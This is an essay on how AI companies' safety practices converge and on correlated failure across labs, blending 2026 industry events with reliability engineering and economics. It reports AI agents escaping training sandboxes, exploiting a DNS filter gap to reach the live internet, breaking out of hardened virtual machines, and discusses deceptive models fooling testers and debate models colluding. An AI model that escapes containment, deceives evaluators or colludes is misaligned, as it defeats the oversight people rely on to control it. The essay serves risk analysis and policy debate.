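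The disclosures came close together, as Rajan's theory of bankers would predict, since one company's admission makes the next less embarrassing. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach may have led other companies to search their own records. Axios reports that Anthropic found its incidents after that disclosure. We would need to know when each company first learned what its models had done to tell these explanations apart. Either way, the other companies' incidents might have stayed hidden longer if OpenAI had not disclosed the breach.

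### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any task where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each task before letting it resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced these steps on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

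Anthropic had reached nearly the opposite conclusion four days earlier. It argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies responded differently even though they had reported similar incidents.

One reason may be that OpenAI had a written threshold for cybersecurity and a model that seemed close to crossing it, whereas Anthropic's policy had no such threshold. Another may be that OpenAI had more reason to worry about losing staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause.

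The first round of improvements was not enough. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had assumed in its written safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitors would catch it if it did.

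OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until OpenAI had fixed the gap and tested the repaired system by attacking it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient. The second pause ended on 1 October.

This time OpenAI changed more of its working methods. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a fully offline setting for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack that setting, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between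 tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

AI companies can therefore tighten their safeguards as well as loosen them, but both pauses were limited. The August pause covered only some training, and the September one lasted eleven days, which is too short to count against Karnofsky's view that no company would slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI could also decide for itself when to end each pause. It said it was still working towards safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments about risk, and called them "an aspirational north star".

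The other three companies seem to have done less, at least in public. None appears to have announced a comparable pause, although Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A shared shock explains why so many incidents came to light that summer, but it explains OpenAI's pauses less well, because those followed failures of OpenAI's own containment and evidence about its own model.

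### Four leaders on one day

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first prominent call for restraint that September, writing on the 6th that no lab had solved alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two days later, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

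In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. That same day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed.

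The order of events complicates the impression that this was imitation of Amodei. Pachocki had written six days earlier, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. In July, senior employees of several leading labs had signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Axios describes a "Pacing the Frontier" letter as the work of the companies, but *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) attributes the July statement to employees. The difference matters because a company is not bound by what its employees sign.

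A summer of break-ins, a public resignation and an open letter could have led all four leaders to the same view. Those events don't explain why the leaders spoke on the same day, but agreeing with an essay takes only a few minutes and requires little of a company. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of common movement than four companies rewriting their policies in a day would be. The firmest promise that day came from Altman, who said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". This is a clear case of one company copying another's commitment and becoming stricter as a result.

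Critics suspected other motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, said technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had just committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety rules and to supporting state laws until Congress passes them. OpenAI's lobbying on particular bills will be better evidence of its intentions than its essays.

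Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

### When moving together becomes illegal

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

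American law makes the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that competitors agreed, not just that they acted alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out, and parallel conduct alone does not suggest a conspiracy.

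But an agreement need not be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict cheap showings of their films. Each could see that the other seven had received it. They imposed the restrictions, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because each knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

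Amodei's essay publicly invited rivals to join him, and three accepted within hours, so the lawsuit has more to start from than parallel conduct alone. The evidence that anyone acted on the invitation is weaker. The film distributors carried out the restrictions, whereas the AI leaders mostly endorsed an idea. OpenAI did stop training eight days later, but it had a specific security failure as a reason, and its rivals did not stop with it.

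If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the companies could not defend it just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unreasonable. A joint technical standard that leaves companies free to compete would be easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of progress.

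The companies disagreed about how much this risk should hold them back. Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for one. In November, antitrust experts answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

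The law therefore treats two of the four causes of labs shifting together very differently. Companies probably break no antitrust law when each loosens its safeguards because it fears the others, but they may have to defend themselves in court if they agree to tighten them together. This legal risk gives companies a reason to coordinate through public statements, which are vague, or through the government.

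### The White House Accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

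The Accord is an explicit but voluntary agreement. Any similar announcements from the six companies in late December will result from its deadline, so they won't be evidence that the companies influenced one another. Awkwardly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Certification did little for the chemical industry when auditors checked only whether a company had a management system, so the Accord's effect depends heavily on what those standards require.

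The steps companies took in 2026 vary a great deal in what they require of anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Statement on slowing automated AI development | Employees of several labs | Nothing, since it asks governments to act |
| 12 September | Calls for slower development | Leaders of four companies | No set slowdown, but Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators |
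| 20 September to 1 October | Pause in training and testing | OpenAI | A real halt, at one company |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies | Safety teams and outside auditors, with no limit on speed |
| 30 November | Proposal for shared limits | OpenAI | Nothing until companies agree on a limit |

Only OpenAI's own pause clearly slowed anything down, and it was neither a joint step nor a response to the others.

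### A shared limit and how to measure it

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that careful labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

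Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The proposal does suggest perplexity as a measure, an idea Pachocki had put forward the week before.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *N* is the number of tokens in a passage and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

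log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities, though he does not know which, at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

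Such a measure might give warning of dangerous abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look better when scored per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −910 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second divides it into 1,700, their scores per token are 0.70 and about 0.54. A limit of 0.68 would stop the second company and not the first, although their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but companies would still have to use the same passages and make sure that no model had seen them in training.

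Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published in November, instead proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law could bind companies that never endorsed the idea and would remove most of the antitrust problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

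Both proposals work only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if each firm quickly discovers when the other resumes racing. A company's self-reported perplexity score would not reveal a stronger model it had kept secret. Evaluators with employee-level access might notice one, but they would have to be free to tell the other companies or a regulator, and neither company's September promise settled whether they would be.

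## How shared failure changes the probability of disaster

Competition seems to make AI companies' safety choices more alike, and a shared limit on capabilities would be a deliberate way to do the same. Whether this similarity makes a disaster more likely depends on how many companies would have to fail for one to happen.

Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of a serious safety failure over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the companies only fail together, both chances are 10%. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, but when they fail together, at least one failure is about a quarter as likely and a failure of all five is 10,000 times as likely.

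The average number of failures is one half in both cases, because dependence makes failures more likely to happen together without changing how likely each one is. If five failures did five times as much harm as one, dependence would not change the expected harm. It would raise the expected harm if society could recover from one failure but not from five at once.

### Common-cause failure

When several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of such failures at commercial nuclear power plants.

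The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate their effect. It divides each company's chance of failure, *p*, into a part that comes from causes affecting every company and a part that is the company's own. The shared fraction is β. If *p* is 10% and β is a fifth, a common cause strikes with probability βp = 2%, and each company fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p = 8%. For five companies, this gives

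P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.92⁵ ≈ 35%,

P(all five fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08⁵ ≈ 2%.

| Each company's risk | How much of it is shared | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10% | A fifth | 35% | 2% |
| 10% | Half | 26% | 5% |
| 10% | All | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | None | 67% | 0.03% |
| 20% | A fifth | 60% | 4% |
| 20% | All | 20% | 20% |

Even a small shared risk removes most of the protection against all five companies failing. If a fifth of each company's risk comes from a common cause, the chance that all five fail is about 2%, which is 2,000 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that 2% comes from the common cause, so the chance that all of them fail would still be about 2% with fifty companies.

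The model is crude because its common cause affects either every company or none. A flaw in a safety test used by three of the five companies, for instance, might mislead only those three. Nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed models that allow for such partial effects, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Nuclear engineers can also estimate the shared fraction from records of past failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI companies, so the one-fifth share used here is only an illustration.

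### Weakest-link risks and best-shot problems

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount provided sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution and sometimes only on the largest, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. A sea wall is a weakest-link good, because it protects an island only as well as its lowest section does. A vaccine is a best-shot good, because if several laboratories look for one, the best they find can protect everybody.

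A weakest-link disaster happens if any one company fails. At a fixed level of strictness, correlation reduces this risk, from 41% to 10% in the example, but erosion increases it. If each company's risk doubles to 20%, the chance of at least one failure rises to 67% when failures are independent. If the companies share a fifth of their risk, the chance is still 60%, above the original 41%.

A best-shot problem remains unsolved only if every company fails, so correlation can remove nearly all the protection that having several companies would give. Erosion matters much less here. If five companies each have an independent 20% risk of failure, they all fail 0.03% of the time. If each company's risk is only 10%, but a fifth of that risk comes from a shared cause that makes them all fail together, they all fail 2% of the time.

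The two kinds of good also give people different reasons to contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people relied on others' contributions least for weakest-link goods and most for best-shot goods. Anyone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good spoils it for everyone, including themselves. But nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, which is the reasoning behind a competitor clause. With a best-shot good, everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work, so AI companies may spend too little on safety research that their rivals could use for free.

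### Which dangers have which form

Most AI dangers fit these categories only roughly.

| Danger or task | Closest form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A very dangerous model escapes human control, or thieves steal it | Weakest-link | One such model may be enough |
| Criminals misuse a model | Mostly weakest-link | They can look for the least protected model, but may not find it or be able to use it |
| A model gives bad medical advice | Sum | Harm grows with the number of people who use each model |
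| Someone must find a hidden danger or invent a safeguard | Best-shot | One company can tell the others |
| Services that people depend on stop working | In between | Customers can switch if enough companies are unaffected |

For the last kind, the threshold might be three failures among five companies. If each company has a 10% risk of failing, the chance that at least three fail is 0.9% if their risks are independent, 2.4% if they share a fifth of their risk, and 10% if they share all of it.

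A single danger can also pose both kinds of problem. Finding a flaw in a common safeguard is a best-shot problem, but fixing it may be a weakest-link problem, because any company that ignores the warning leaves its own model exposed. Suppose there is an 83% chance that at least one of five companies finds the flaw and tells the others, and each company then has an independent 90% chance of fixing it. The probability that all five fix it is 0.83 × 0.9⁵, or about 49%. Several independent research programmes therefore help less if some companies are slow to act on what the others find.

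The companies also have to tell one another. Had OpenAI kept quiet about the Hugging Face breach, its discovery would have protected only OpenAI.

### What one careful company can supply

A company that becomes much more careful does little by itself to reduce weakest-link risks. If its chance of failure falls from 10% to 1% while the other four companies stay at 10%, the chance of at least one failure falls only from 41% to 35%.

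A company can achieve more by producing knowledge that others can use. Suppose five companies work independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding a way to detect a type of deception by AI models. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five follow the same research plan and succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%. Variety in research may therefore be worth protecting even where variety in security standards is not.

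A careful company can also sell a safer product. If it has 30% of an industry's users and halves their accident rate, the industry's total accidents fall by about 15%, assuming the rate was originally the same at every company. This doesn't stop attackers, who can choose another company's model.

It can also show that a safeguard is practical. OpenAI's monitoring of what happens inside its models is expensive, but a rival can no longer easily claim that such monitoring is impossible, and a regulator that wanted to require it could consider its actual cost.

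In a best-shot problem, where one company's success is enough to prevent disaster, a company can reduce the overall risk by failing independently of the others, even if it is no safer than they are. Suppose four companies always fail together, 10% of the time. If a fifth always fails with them, the chance that all five fail is 10%. If the fifth has the same 10% risk but fails independently, that chance drops to 1%, and if it also cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance drops to 0.1%. The more closely the other companies' failures are linked, the more the outcome depends on the independent company.

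### Separately written programs that failed together

AI companies may never have been independent enough for a figure like 0.001% to apply. Software engineers had a similar worry in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and accepting the majority's answer. They expected that a mistake in one version would rarely appear in the others.

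Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each program on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

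Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame. A bad lecture at one university could not explain the pattern either, because the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

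The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Changing the programming language seems to have made little difference.

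But having several versions still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that went with the majority answer failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Partial independence among AI companies could likewise be worth having, even if it is far from complete.

The laws, standards and templates that AI companies' safety frameworks share are much like the ambiguous instructions. If one of these documents leaves out a danger or describes it badly, several companies may make the same mistake without copying one another.

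### Why separate work can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work need not lead to independent failures. Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the proportion of programmers whose programs would get it wrong. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, this is

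P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ,

where *p* is the average difficulty. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every case is equally difficult.

The same formula can describe AI companies looking for dangers in their models. Suppose each company misses easy dangers 5% of the time and hard ones 55% of the time, and one danger in ten is hard. Each company then misses 10% of dangers overall. The variance in the miss rate across dangers is 0.0225, so two companies both miss a danger 3.25% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. All five miss it 0.5% of the time, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This happens even though no company in the example has copied another, shared staff with it or responded to its conduct.

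Agreement among companies is also less reassuring when some dangers are hard for everyone. If the five companies followed the majority's view, they would miss a danger 6% of the time, compared with 0.9% if their errors were independent. Outsiders would most want to rely on a consensus about the hard dangers, but the majority would miss those 59% of the time, more often than a single company working alone.

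Preventing companies from imitating one another would not make their failures independent, because a model that is skilled at deceiving testers might fool every company, even if each designed its tests separately.

Companies that change their policies together do not necessarily fail together. Suppose again that a single coin toss decides whether all five companies are strict or lax. Each company now has a 5% risk of failure if strict and 15% if lax, and their failures are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one failure is then 39%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.004%. If each company tossed its own coin, these figures would be 41% and 0.001%. Sharing a coin makes a joint failure about four times as likely, but still very unlikely.

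A shared blind spot is much more dangerous than a shared level of strictness, because it can cause safeguards to fail at strict and lax companies at the same time. Whether companies' published promises change together is a poor guide to whether they share blind spots. Two companies could weaken their frameworks in the same month but rely on quite different safeguards, and two others could use the same flawed test without changing their promises at all.

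### Shared mistakes among language models

AI companies increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this practice as a default tool of AI oversight. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, the companies that rely on them may make the same mistakes too.

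There is strong evidence that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

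Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which could mislead even unrelated models. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone using one model to check another.

Programming tests show how much protection the shared errors remove. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions and following the majority on each test raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. This was less than half the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently. Groups of solutions from a single model achieved less than a third, so mixing models helped.

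*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted only 2.1% from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

An investigator who compares AI companies only two at a time can misjudge how often they all fail together, because the same failure rates for pairs can occur with different rates for the whole group. In the example with easy and hard dangers, each company failed 10% of the time, any two failed together 3.25% of the time, and all five failed together 0.5% of the time. A common cause that strikes 2.7% of the time can produce the same rates for single companies and pairs, but all five then fail together 2.7% of the time, more than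 five times as often.

Another way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

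By this formula, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, and the panel's majority vote was hardly more accurate than its best member. By the same formula, five companies whose errors had a correlation of 0.25 would be equivalent to 2.5 independent companies.

Choosing more varied models may still reduce shared errors less than choosing better ones. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, the correlation fell while shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

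The reason is that shared errors depend on both the level of error and the correlation. If two models, or two companies, have the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *r*, then

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two companies each have an error rate of 10%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 2.0%. A regulator with limited resources might therefore prevent more joint failures by making both companies safer than by making them less alike.

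These experiments tested how models answer questions and solve programming problems, not how companies make decisions about risk. Companies also employ people, commission outside tests and learn from what happens after release, so their mistakes may be less alike than their models'. The results are most worrying for safeguards that leave the final check to another model.

### Shared methods and evaluators

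Companies can also share a weakness because they use the same methods to make models safe. They often combine several methods in the hope that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

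Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the usual way of training models: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if models' abilities improved very suddenly or went far beyond human level, if models learned early to feign good behaviour, or if training on one narrow bad task made them misbehave widely. They could also fail if judging an answer were as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

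Other methods have different weaknesses. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, could expose a model that feigns good behaviour, but it might fail if the two models colluded. Methods that change a model's internal representations avoid collusion but might fail against a deceptive model. Dung and Mai suggest that these approaches could cover most of each other's weaknesses, if developers can make them work together.

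Their comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on argument, not measurement. But it identifies a way competition could make companies fail together even if they don't copy each other. The methods that share the most weaknesses are also the cheapest to add to existing systems. If every company looks for cheap safeguards that don't slow its models down, they may all choose the same ones.

Staff who move between companies can carry the same assumptions with them, and METR and other outside groups advise several companies at once. The danger depends on whether outside advice adds to a company's own work or replaces it. Suppose each company's tests miss a serious danger 20% of the time, and an outside evaluator that works for all five misses it 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, the results are as follows.

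| Who looks for the danger | At least one company misses it | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | 67% | 0.03% |
| Each company and the evaluator | 7% | 0.003% |
| Only the evaluator | 10% | 10% |

A shared evaluator improves both figures if the companies keep doing their own tests. If they stop, they become much more likely to miss the danger together, even though each company is more accurate than before. The middle row is probably too optimistic, since the evaluator may miss the same danger the companies do. Its estimate would be more realistic if the evaluator used different tests and hired people with different training.

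### A strict standard against diversity

Uniformity is sometimes safer than diversity. Suppose a regulator imposed a strict standard that cut each company's risk to 1% but made all five fail for the same reasons. The chance of at least one failure and the chance of five would both be 1%. If the five companies instead failed independently, each with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 41%. The uniform standard is therefore better for a weakest-link risk, where one failure is enough to cause disaster.

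The independent companies seem better for a best-shot problem, since all five fail together only 0.001% of the time. But if they share more than a tenth of their 10% risk, a common cause makes them all fail more than 1% of the time, and the strict standard is better by both measures. The experiments with programs and language models suggest that a tenth is not much to share, so anyone who defends weak but varied safeguards has to show that they really are varied.

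The case for a uniform standard depends just as heavily on the 1% failure rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the people who wrote the standard overlooked something important, and that the standard then fails half the time. The risk becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%, and all five companies still fail together. That is far better than the 41% for a weakest-link risk, but for a best-shot problem it is worse than the 2% for weaker companies that share a fifth of their risk.

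A standard can also require a result and let each company choose its method. If five companies each had a 1% risk of failure, reached by different methods, and shared only a fifth of that risk, at least one would fail 4% of the time and all five would fail 0.2% of the time. This is worse than identical safeguards of the same strength for weakest-link risks, but better for best-shot risks. For both kinds, it is better than five weaker companies that each have a 10% risk and share a fifth of it.

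Regulators can check a method more easily than a result. They can see whether a company has installed a particular monitor, but a 1% risk of catastrophe is almost impossible to measure. They may therefore prescribe the same safeguards for every company, even if they would prefer variety. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways in which parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. AI regulators could similarly ask which safeguards, suppliers and tests companies have in common.

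### Safer banks in a more fragile system

Companies may resist variety because it can make each of them less safe. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) analyses this conflict using a model in which each bank divides its money among several assets and fails if its losses are too large. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money widely. But if all banks hold the same mix of assets, they are more likely to fail together, which damages the economy more than separate failures would.

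A simplified example has two banks and two assets. In a given year, each asset has a 9% chance of a moderate crash and a 2% chance of a severe one, independently of the other. A bank with all its money in one asset fails if that asset crashes at all. A bank that splits its money equally between the two survives one moderate crash, but fails if both assets crash or if either crashes severely.

| What the banks do | Each bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
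|---|---|---|
| Each puts everything in a different asset | 11% | 1.2% |
| Both divide their money equally | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Each bank is less than half as likely to fail if it divides its money, so its owners will want to do so. But the two banks are then four times as likely to fail together. With these numbers, specialised banks are better for society only if two failures at once would do more than about 5.5 times as much damage as one.

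If every AI company adopts the combination of safeguards that experts consider best, each may become safer, but one unexpected problem could then defeat the safeguards at all of them. A company that uses an unusual combination may be less safe itself while giving the world some insurance against a mistake by the experts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the danger. Extra risk at any company is hard to justify for a weakest-link risk, where one failure may be catastrophic, but the insurance may be quite valuable for a best-shot problem.

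The conflict is less severe for AI companies than for banks. A bank that buys more of one asset has less money for the others, whereas an AI company can often add an unusual safeguard and keep the usual ones. Adding one still takes staff time and computing power, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so the company has little commercial reason to do it.

Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways. Governments might similarly pay for AI safety methods that no company would choose by itself. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to use the most expensive methods for fear of falling behind, and that a well-funded public project would be better placed to try them.
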